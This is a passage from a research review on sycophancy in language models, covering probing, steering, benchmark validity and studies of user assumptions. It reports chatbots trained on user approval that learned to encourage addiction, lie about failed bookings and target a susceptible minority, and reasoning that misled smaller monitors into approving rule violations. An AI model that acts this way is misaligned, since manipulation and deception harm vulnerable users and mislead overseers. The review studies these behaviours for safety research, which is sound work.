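| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

Expertise made no difference or slightly reduced agreement when users described themselves, but it raised agreement by 6 to 11 percentage points in all four models when the person described was a third party. The paper reports that users' own claims had an effect of no more than 4.4% for any model, but its full results show a range of 7.2 points for Pythia, which was not instruction-tuned.

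The same results support the finding that first-person wording matters. Across all seven models and three levels of expertise, agreement was about 16 points higher with "I" than with "they", somewhat more than the 13.6% reported in the paper. Both versions name the same option, so naming it can't by itself explain the gap.

The evidence that models don't encode expertise is weak. Wang and colleagues reduced Llama's last-layer activations to their main directions of variation and found that activations for the three levels of expertise overlapped, while those for opinions without an introduction formed a separate group. But prompts with and without an introduction differ in many ways, and that large difference can hide a smaller one between beginners and experts. A probe trained to distinguish the levels would be a better test, especially at earlier layers.

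Joswin and colleagues found that status had a large effect when it belonged to a third party. Their prompts included a hint that attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Accuracy without a hint was roughly 60%. The physician's hint reduced it to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma, while the first-year student's had almost no effect.

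They suggest several reasons for the disagreement with Wang and colleagues: medical ranks carry more authority than descriptions of competence, the earlier study often paired expertise with an unrelated subject, and models may discount what users say about themselves because anyone can claim to be a professor. The table supports the last explanation, because the same descriptions had an effect when they referred to someone else. A user may therefore get more agreement by writing "my doctor thinks it's B" than "I'm a doctor and I think it's B".

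A monitor could not easily detect the effect of a physician's hint with a single "authority" direction. For each question, Joswin and colleagues measured how the hint changed the model's activation. Adding that change to the run without the hint produced the hinted answer 63% to 82% of the time. Adding the average change across questions did so at most 7% of the time, no better than adding a random vector. The hinted letter varies between questions, so averaging may have cancelled out the part that identifies the answer.

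### Deference, evidence or a mere mention

Naming an option can be enough to change a model's answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models to reconsider after a neutral message that offered an alternative without endorsing it. They first measured how consistently each model answered the original question by sampling it 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy

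H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of samples that chose option a. H is 0 if every sample agrees and 1 if they split evenly between two options. Averaged across models, the switching rate on the four sets of questions was 10% to 29% when H was 0, and 30% to 40% otherwise. For GPT-5.4 on business questions, it was 13.9% and 29.9%.

Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy", but in these tests the user has not stated a belief. The model may switch because a request to reconsider suggests that its first answer was wrong, or because somebody has just mentioned the other option. Models generally switched more when the user endorsed the alternative, and more still when the message attributed it to a physician or a panel of economists. The researchers describe this as an effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the experts are third parties, as in the medical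 experiment.

The mere mention of an answer can't fully explain why models choose it, because they also abandon answers that the user only doubts. Shapira and colleagues included prompts in which the user questioned the correct option without naming another, for example by writing that "east" didn't look right. If repetition alone drove the answer, this should have favoured "east", but for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they collected 256 cases in which such doubt moved the model to a wrong answer.

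Their other experiments suggest that models treat claims largely as evidence. When the user and a more credible source each backed a different wrong answer, frontier models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than the user's. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Models that resist users tend to resist credible sources too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected useful corrections.

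Shapira and colleagues then set 1,000 of Llama's weights to zero, choosing those that most supported deference to users. When Llama had first answered wrongly and somebody asserted the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose as follows:

| Who asserted the right answer | Original model | After removing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 5.91 | 2.95 |
| A source described as reliable | 6.14 | 2.86 |

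A rise of 5.91 multiplies the odds by about 370, and a rise of 2.95 by about 19. The edit weakened the effect of both speakers about equally, although the researchers chose the weights using only examples with users. Llama could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the edit had not simply damaged its ability to use context.

Repeating the selection using only outside sources gave an overlap of about a third of the 1,000 weights, compared with 70% to 85% when using different examples of user pressure. Some of the mechanism may therefore be specific to users, which would fit the extra agreement that "I believe" produced.

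None of these experiments changed the model's representation of what the user believes without also changing the wording of the prompt. A direct test would train a probe for that belief, edit the activations so that the model represents the user as believing something else, and check whether the answer changes to match. Editing the model's representation of a neighbour's belief in the same way would show whether any effect is specific to the user.

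### The sentence where the reasoning turns

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes mention the user's view. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, a student workshop paper, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) located the sentences that commit such a model to the user's wrong answer. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions that each model usually got right without pressure. The user talked about their worries or a personal connection to the subject, then suggested a wrong answer.

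For each sentence in the reasoning, the researchers generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. The sentence's importance is the drop in accuracy:

importance = accuracy before − accuracy after

If 16 of 20 continuations from just before a sentence are correct, and 4 of 20 from just after it are, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Any sentence that scores at least 0.5 is a *sycophantic anchor*. In the Llama-based model, 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in sycophancy contained a sentence with an effect this large, compared with 13% of those that ended correctly.

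In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation were the most common events at plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. It then cited the destroyed village as a reason to lean towards the user's answer, and its preference reversed. The reversal looks like a response to the person, but the story also makes tidal waves a more prominent topic. Attributing the same story to somebody other than the user would help separate these explanations. Plausible but false reasoning was the most common kind of anchor, at 41%, while 22% explicitly deferred to the user's answer.

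Linear probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy. The text baseline gives a less encouraging picture. With a lower importance threshold of 0.2, the results were:

| Model | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
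| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe has a clear advantage only on the Llama-based model. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon stores the signal in parts of its unusual architecture that their probes don't reach. But they are inconsistent about Falcon's layer 34, reporting chance accuracy in their explanation and 79.3% in the main results.

They also argue that sycophancy develops during the reasoning. Their evidence is that probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt than at the anchor. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points between the two for the Llama-based model (from 55% to 73%), but by less than 9 for the smallest Qwen model, whose probe was 68% accurate at the end of the prompt. For that model, much of what the probe detects may be present before the reasoning begins.

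These results concern factual questions and may not carry over to flattery or agreement on matters of opinion. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that removing their 1,000 weights also reduced excessive praise or validation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B represents factual and opinion sycophancy in a more unified way than Llama 3.1 8B does. A probe trained on wrong answers to science questions could therefore miss praise for a bad poem, and whether it does may depend on the model.

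## Assumptions about what the user wants, and sycophancy

When someone shows a chatbot a bad poem, the reply may depend on whether the model assumes they want praise or criticism. The most direct test so far of whether such assumptions cause sycophancy is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that models flatter people partly because the models underestimate how often users want information instead of reassurance. They had models state their assumptions about users, trained probes to find these assumptions in the activations, and steered along the probes' directions to see whether the replies changed.

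A stated assumption is what a model writes when someone asks it about the user. Earlier experiments found that models often avoid answering direct questions about a user's race or gender. They may answer questions about what the user wants more readily, but those answers may still have little to do with how they produce their replies to the user.

### Three guesses or nine scores

Cheng and colleagues used an open-ended method and a structured one. In the open-ended method, the model writes three possible "mental models" of the user, each with a name, description and probability, and then replies. In the structured method, it scores each of nine dimensions from 0 to 1, with an explanation. Five dimensions come from a psychological classification of the kinds of support people seek. The researchers added the other four because they expected them to affect sycophancy.

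In one example, a user has told a coworker that it is unhealthy to be fat and asks whether that was wrong, while admitting that nobody had requested the advice. Llama 3.3 70B's three guesses were "Enthusiastic Helper" (0.5), "Unintentional Insulter" (0.3) and "Self-Centered" (0.2). Its scores were:

| Dimension | Expected effect on sycophancy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking validation | Raises | 0.6 |
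| User is right | Raises | 0.2 |
| User has more information than the model | Raises | 0.4 |
| Seeking emotional support | Raises | 0.6 |
| Seeking companionship | Raises | 0.2 |
| Seeking to belong to a group | Raises | 0.1 |
| Seeking objectivity | Lowers | 0.8 |
| Seeking information and guidance | Lowers | 0.3 |
| Seeking practical help | Lowers | 0.0 |

The model gave this user fairly high scores for wanting both validation and objectivity, which is reasonable, since people often want an honest opinion and hope it will be favourable. None of the three open-ended guesses was mainly about wanting validation, so the 0.6 for validation may be partly due to the structured prompt mentioning it.

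### Measuring social sycophancy

*ELEPHANT* (2025), the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues built on, defines social sycophancy using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image people want to maintain in front of others. A model can protect a user's face too much by affirming misguided behaviour or avoiding a needed correction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies about personal conflicts affected how its 1,604 participants judged the conflict and what they intended to do about it.

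The first version of the benchmark counted five behaviours, and Cheng and colleagues used three from a later version. *Validation* means comforting users or acknowledging their feelings. *Indirectness* means offering suggestions instead of telling users what to do. *Framing* means accepting the premise of a question, for example by helping someone manage their insecurity about a partner's late wife without questioning whether they have any reason to feel insecure.

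The benchmark originally labelled each reply yes or no for each behaviour. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rate replies from 1 to 5 instead, to detect smaller changes. These ratings predicted people's yes-or-no judgements with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.87.

Three of their datasets concern personal matters: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and 800 messages about conflicts between people. The others contain 7,283 trivia prompts, in many of which the user suggests an answer; questions that assume something false about cancer; and ordinary chats from WildChat.

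### How often models assume that users want validation

On the three personal datasets, the phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 12% to 16% of the open-ended outputs, more often than any other two-word phrase. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in an average of 15% of outputs across models, but in 28% of GPT-4o's and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the outputs for the personal datasets, but in only 2% for ordinary chats.

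The cancer questions fit the hypothesis less well. "Emotional support" (12%) and "seeking reassurance" (11%) were common there, but "seeking information" (16%) was more common. On trivia, "seeking confirmation" appeared in 15% of outputs, which makes sense when a user has suggested an answer.

To check the guesses, Cheng and colleagues had models list ten for each of 90 prompts, then showed people the first, fifth and tenth. People rated the accuracy of the best one at 4.3 out of 5 for GPT-4o, and at 3.7 for Gemini and Llama 70B. The models were worse at ranking their guesses than at producing plausible ones. People chose the model's first guess only a little over 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

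Three people also scored the same prompts on the nine dimensions. The largest models' scores predicted the human scores with an average AUC of about 0.72. Agreement was highest for emotional support, at 0.90 or more, and much lower for objectivity-seeking, at 0.60 to 0.69. The raters saw only the messages, so their scores reflect how other people read them, which may differ from what the writers wanted.

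### Finding the assumptions in the activations

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the nine scores from activations averaged over the user's whole prompt. The scores came from GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 70B and, for the smaller model only, Llama 8B. This gave 63 probes. For each, the researchers kept the layer that predicted the scores best on test data, generally a middle layer.

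On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores for the 70B model and 50% for the 8B model. Emotional support was the easiest to predict, at 91% and 77%. The probes were also tested on distinguishing scores above 0.7 from those below 0.3, which leaves out the ambiguous cases in between. Their average AUC was 0.81 to 0.85 on the 70B model and 0.72 to 0.81 on the 8B model, depending on whose scores they were predicting.

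The researchers calculated AUC separately for each dataset, so a probe could not succeed just by distinguishing Reddit posts from trivia. Probes trained only on requests for advice also worked nearly as well on the other datasets. But a text baseline would be useful, because words such as "hurt" and "worried" may predict the emotional-support scores almost as well as the activations do.

### What steering changed

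The researchers then steered both models along the probes' directions as the models wrote replies. The table shows the results for Llama 70B with probes trained on its own scores. Each figure is the rank correlation between steering strength and sycophancy. It is 1 if sycophancy rises with every increase in strength and −1 if it falls with every increase. Figures between about −0.79 and 0.79 are not statistically significant.

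| Steering towards | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking validation | 1.00 | 0.39 | −0.32 |
| User is right | −0.58 | −0.86 | 0.93 |
| User has more information | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.75 |
| Seeking emotional support | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Seeking companionship | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Seeking to belong to a group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Seeking objectivity | −0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
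| Seeking information and guidance | −1.00 | −0.43 | −0.99 |
| Seeking practical help | 0.93 | −0.52 | 0.86 |

Steering towards emotional support, companionship or belonging had the expected effect on comforting language and indirect advice. Steering towards information-seeking made the replies less comforting and more likely to challenge the user's premise. Steering towards practical help did not have the predicted effect. It increased validation with some of the seven probes and reduced it with others.

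A correlation of 1 means the score rose steadily, but the total rise may be small. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall change in framing as small, and framing is the measure closest to whether the model goes along with a mistaken user.

Steering lowered the general quality of replies, as scored by a separate model, by at most about 10%. Steering along probes trained directly to predict sycophancy reduced sycophancy about as much as the first method did, but it lowered quality by more than half in the worst case. The researchers conclude that assumptions are an intermediate step between the message and the sycophantic reply. The difference in quality is a good practical reason to prefer their method, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, since one direction may simply disrupt the model less than another.

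The effects on factual answers were weaker and less consistent. Steering with most probes did not significantly change how often the user's wrong suggestion led the model to a wrong answer. Steering Llama 70B to assume the user had more information lowered its accuracy even on plain trivia questions. The researchers suggest that steering can't supply missing knowledge, which a model would need to correct a false belief about cancer.

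### The prediction about objectivity

Cheng and colleagues found that steering a model toward assuming that the user wanted an objective view made its advice more indirect, significantly so for six of the seven probes. They had expected this steering to make the model less sycophantic. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so gives more direct advice.

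The indirectness measure supports this explanation. A reply that begins "you might want to try" scores high, while one that tells the user to stop wasting money scores low. A model that assumes the user wants a balanced view will offer several options, which the scale counts as sycophancy.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmark's original yes-or-no scorers on 50 model-written replies that reached the conclusion supported by the evidence but phrased their advice as suggestions. The indirectness scorer flagged all 50, while the researchers' own judge, which assesses whether the reply is justified, flagged none.

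Steering towards objectivity also increased factual sycophancy and made the model worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer, and indirect phrasing doesn't explain these results as easily. The trivia scores came from matching text patterns, which may have misread hedged answers, but a language model scored the cancer answers. Whatever the cause, making a model assume that its users want objectivity is not a safe remedy for sycophancy.

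After seeing the results, Cheng and colleagues removed objectivity from the group of assumptions they expected to lower sycophancy. Their later averages for that group therefore fit the original hypothesis better than they would with objectivity included.

### A change of assumption or a change of tone

Steering towards "seeking validation" might make the model represent the user as wanting comfort, and so write a comforting reply. Or it might just make the model write more warmly, whatever it assumes about the user. The validation measure can't distinguish these explanations because phrases such as "I completely understand" score highly in either case.

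Pulipaka and colleagues showed that the original validation scorer also doesn't distinguish warm but honest replies from flattery. They created 50 pairs of replies that shared a warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion supported by the evidence, while the other endorsed the user regardless of the evidence. The validation scorer flagged all the honest replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing scorer did better, flagging 10% of the honest replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the style of the honest replies, it flagged 70% to 96% of them.

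The framing results are still the best available check on whether steering changes more than tone. All seven emotional-support probes made the model more validating, but none significantly changed framing, so there is no good evidence that they made the model accept more of the user's mistaken premises. The evidence is stronger for information-seeking, where six of the seven probes made the model challenge users' premises more.

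Another control shows that the probes respond to what a prompt implies about the user. Cheng and colleagues took 300 prompts and added an instruction to assume either that the user was seeking emotional support or that the user was not, and did the same for the other dimensions. Scores differed in the expected direction for 61 of the 63 probes. Both versions mention emotional support, so detecting that phrase alone would not distinguish them. However, this control does not test whether steering works by changing the model's assumption.

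The Reddit posts would allow a better test, because readers had already agreed that each writer was in the wrong. A researcher could steer the model and ask it for only a one-word verdict, which leaves no room for a warmer tone. If steering towards validation-seeking made the model say that fewer of these writers were in the wrong, the steering would have changed its judgement. Human ratings could also help if they scored agreement and tone separately. The questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) does this by distinguishing uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and excitement.

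*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models were also more sycophantic about users' stated beliefs. So even if steering initially only makes the tone warmer, the model may then be more likely to agree with the user.

### Whether models use the assumptions they state

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes. Evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated assumptions about what the user wants meet the second condition.

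Models' stated assumptions predict their replies. Replies tended to be more comforting when the model gave a higher score for emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and to accept more of the user's framing when it scored the user as more likely to be right (0.47). But the model wrote its assumptions just before its reply, so the written assumptions may have influenced the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that asking for the scores could make replies more sycophantic.

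They also checked whether steering changed what the models stated. If a probe's direction represents the assumption that the model reports, steering away from it should lower the stated score. This happened for 17 of the 27 probes on Llama 70B but only 15 of the 36 on Llama 8B. For the other 31 probes, steering didn't reliably change the stated assumption in the expected direction, even where it changed the reply.

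If a model has special access to its own assumptions, it should describe them better than another model can. The probes on Llama 8B give no sign of this. They reached an average AUC of 0.81 when trained to predict Llama 70B's assumptions but only 0.72 when trained to predict Llama 8B's own, partly because the small model's answers were generally poor. The probes on Llama 70B did slightly better with that model's own scores (0.85) than with those of GPT-4o (0.82) or Gemini (0.81). But Llama 70B's scores also worked best for the probes on Llama 8B, so they may just be easier to predict. The probes may detect what any capable reader would infer from the message, more than something particular to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly concludes that evidence for models' privileged access to their own states is mixed.

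In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) found a case where the stated assumption about the user did not match the reply. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The texts for one copy described most users as wanting to exploit others, and the texts for another described most as wanting to help others. They then applied both of Cheng and colleagues' methods to 300 requests for advice.

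The copy trained on exploitative users was more inclined to assume that users wanted validation rather than objectivity, but it scored lowest of all versions on all three measures of sycophancy. If that assumption reliably caused sycophancy, this copy should have scored highest. In the original model, the stated score for validation-seeking had a correlation of 0.31 with how comforting the reply was, compared with −0.02 in this copy.

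The open-ended guesses suggest why. The copy's guesses mentioned manipulation, deception or gaining an advantage over others in 36% of cases, compared with at most 8% for the other versions. For example, one user didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated and seeking balance, while the copy described her as using the task for "emotional leverage". A model may comfort someone who wants validation because they are hurt, but not someone it assumes wants validation for a manipulative plan.

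The training also changed other things, including the model's scores on tests of narcissism and psychopathy, so its replies may have become less comforting for reasons unrelated to its assumptions about users. Even so, someone monitoring this model could not use a high validation-seeking score to predict a flattering reply.

### Long conversations and delusions

Cheng and colleagues also applied the structured method to eight real transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during delusional conversations with chatbots. Each transcript had more than 500 turns. In all three models they tested, the assumptions expected to raise sycophancy, especially emotional support, belonging and companionship, scored higher than those expected to lower it.

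With GPT-4o and Gemini, these scores also rose as the conversations went on. With Llama 70B, both groups of scores fell, which the researchers suggest may be because it handles long texts poorly. The models were reading finished transcripts, so the scores don't establish what the original chatbots assumed. The users may also have come to want more companionship, in which case the rising scores would be correct. Comparing these conversations with equally long, harmless ones would help show whether the rise is a warning sign.

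In 20-turn simulations with a suggestible user, the scores for emotional support, belonging, companionship and the user's information advantage rose in all three models. But the score for validation-seeking fell for Gemini and Llama 70B and showed no clear trend for GPT-4o. A monitor that tracked only validation-seeking would have missed the rise in the other scores.

The simulations also suggest that assumptions can reinforce themselves. When the researchers kept the model's earlier stated assumptions in the conversation, the scores that were already rising increased even more. A product that stores a model's assumptions about its users could have the same problem.

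### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues argue that models assume users want reassurance because the models learn from conversations between people, where a question like "I didn't mess that up, did I?" is often a request for comfort. Someone who types the same question to an AI may want an honest answer.

To test this, they had people choose the main kind of support they associated with a question: information, reassurance about oneself, or emotional comfort. Some questions came from the Reddit forum, and others were written in pairs about the same situation, such as "this outfit looks okay, right?" and a request to assess whether the outfit fits the dress code. The table shows how often people chose reassurance or comfort.

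| Type of question | Asked of a person | Asked of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worded to seek reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts by someone in the wrong | 68% | 54% |
| Worded to seek information | 20% | 23% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. But people in the AI group imagined asking the question and chose the support they would expect, while the others chose the support the asker was seeking. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between what people want and what they expect to get. A second experiment avoided this problem by describing the same texts either simply as messages or as messages to an AI. People again thought that those writing to an AI wanted more information and practical help.

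Even with an AI, more than half of the answers for the first two types of question were reassurance or comfort. A model that assumes these users want some reassurance will often be right, but it may err by giving reassurance without an honest assessment.

It is also unclear how far the models misjudged users, because the models scored each kind of support separately while people had to choose one. On the Reddit posts, the models' scores averaged 0.73 for validation-seeking and 0.76 for information-seeking, so they did reflect the wish for information. The researchers report that, more often than people's expectations of AI would justify, the six assumptions expected to raise sycophancy scored higher than the three expected to lower it. But one of those three is practical help, which scored only 0.06 on these posts. The group averages are 0.53 and 0.48, and without practical help the second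 rises to about 0.70. The comparison depends heavily on a kind of support that hardly anyone seeks in these posts.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that people want less comfort from AI than from someone close to them, but not that they want more information from it. In the study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated the importance of different kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support and reassurance from the person, but about the same amount of information from both.

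People may also choose a different kind of AI from the one they say they want. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. But in a three-week study, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

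*Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the wording of a message can also affect sycophancy. Models could use wording to adjust their assumptions, but the same wording may mean different things from different users. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI thought it was nearly as supportive as a human and better at giving advice. Those who chose a human thought humans were better at both. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 students wanted clear goals from a chatbot described as a coach and warmth from one described as a friend, but valued listening and validation in both.

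## Models that treat particular users differently without saying so

Two behavioural studies show what a monitor of user models would have to detect. In the 2024 study, a small model trained on users' approval learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a susceptible minority while treating everyone else well. In the 2026 study, frontier models answered differently when told that the user was a well-known researcher, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. Neither study examined the models' activations, so they don't show whether a probe would have detected the different treatment.

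### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They used Llama 3 8B as the chatbot and, in most settings, also as the simulated user that rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the best-rated conversations and less like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

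| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

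Llama had already had safety training, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful. The simulated users gave these ratings because they were instructed to, and the booking tool always failed, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can arise but not how often it would with real customers. The models are also long out of date.

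### Learning whom to target

Most people in therapy would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups, and only the susceptible group rated harmful encouragement highly. They gave the chatbot notes about each user, as if from its memory of earlier conversations, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

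A little arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by g and lowers anybody else's by l, and the chance that the current user is susceptible is q. Encouragement earns more on average only if

q·g > (1 − q)·l, or q > l / (g + l)

Suppose that behaving badly raises a chatbot's rating by g = 4 with a susceptible user and lowers it by l = 6 with anyone else (both values are invented). Behaving badly then raises the expected rating only if the probability q that the user is susceptible exceeds 0.6. If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot can't tell which ones, it gets the highest average rating by behaving well with everybody. If it can tell, it gets a higher average by behaving badly with only the susceptible users. Training on ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for using any information that distinguishes the two groups.

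A model can single out susceptible users by a trait that has nothing to do with vulnerability. In one variant of the experiment, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful at first. A probe trained to detect "this user is easily led" might find nothing unusual in the favourite-colour version, although the harm would be the same.

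In another variant, the chatbot had no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so it had to infer the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these variants were susceptible, which made the groups easier to learn to tell apart than when only 2% were.

### How averages hide the harm

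The overall rate of harmful replies is a weighted average:

overall rate = f·(rate for susceptible users) + (1 − f)·(rate for everybody else)

where f is the share of users who are susceptible. If f is 0.02 and the two rates are 90% and 0.1%, the overall rate is 1.9%. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no susceptible users at all, and a good chance of dismissing one or two bad replies as ordinary mistakes.

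Standard benchmarks are worse for this purpose because their prompts usually describe no user, which makes f zero. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original Llama on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

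An auditor who compared equal numbers of susceptible and other users would see the difference immediately. But the auditor has to know which groups to compare, and few people would think to group therapy patients by favourite colour.

### What the chatbot wrote before it answered

Williams and colleagues also gave a trained chatbot a private scratchpad to reason in before replying. It had been trained without one, and 10% of the users in its training had been susceptible. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through his shifts. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the chatbot reasoned about the dangers of a relapse and suggested other ways to cope. When they described him as overly dependent on its guidance, it told him he needed the drug. In its scratchpad,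 it cited his dependence and a need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy".

A monitor reading this scratchpad would have found much to report. But the chatbot usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own good, and sometimes misread the notes to do so. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it, and another wrongly said the doctors were certain he would die without it.

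These examples are hard to generalize from. The researchers picked them by hand, and the scratchpad was informative only after they instructed the chatbot to keep asking itself why it had each goal. With milder instructions, its reasoning was vague. The chatbot had also learned the harmful behaviour without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning in the scratchpad may justify the behaviour rather than cause it.

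Such justifications can mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B towards one kind of answer, such as recommending immediate rewards, then instructed it to do the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the instructions more often and wrote arguments that it was following them. The monitor was a copy of the same model without this training. In a growing number of cases, it caught the violation when it saw only the answer but approved it when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled a larger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most two of about 60 cases. Companies often use small monitors to save money, so the smaller monitor's errors matter in practice.

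### Later work on users' weaknesses

Research since 2024 has found models that harm some users more than others, though nobody trained them to do so. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that warmth training raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points across five models. It also made the models more sycophantic, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. A test that used only cheerful or neutral messages would have underestimated the problem.

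Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Their experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. How often the model used these tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked, so a monitor that only counts them can't estimate the harm.

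The largest study of detection, by Jiang and colleagues, uses only text. Their airline assistant used a customer's lack of money to sell a voucher, and they trained classifiers to distinguish sales pitches that exploit what a customer disclosed from those that don't. The best classifier was 79% accurate when it read only the assistant's reply and 83% accurate when it also read the customer's message. Language models not trained for this task averaged at most 62%.

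Whether a reply is exploitative depends on the customer's message more than those averages suggest. The researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now", and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On those cases, a classifier that read only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that also read the customer's message was 96% accurate.

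Classifiers did worst on replies to vulnerable customers, who most needed the protection. When open models wrote the replies, the classifiers missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pitches to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for the other customers. The researchers suggest that replies comforting a worried customer and replies exploiting the worry are worded similarly.

It was also hard to tell from the text why the assistant had made the pitch. When the operator told it to hide its sales goal, a classifier trained on open sales pitches did little better than chance at detecting whether a pitch by an unfamiliar commercial model came from such a goal (an AUC of 0.53). Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the AUC to 0.84. Activations might help, because the assistant has to process its hidden instructions even if it never repeats them, but Jiang and colleagues didn't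 test this.

Some recent models resist exploiting users' vulnerabilities to advance an operator's goal. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4 mini did push it, but it was less likely to exploit the worries of customers who were worried about money than to bring up money with customers who weren't.

### What changes when the model recognises the user

Chatbots increasingly receive information about who is using them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the user's account email address into the model's context. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this channel to present Claude with 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Each identity consisted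 of an email address, a folder name, and a memory file with the user's name and employer or occupation.

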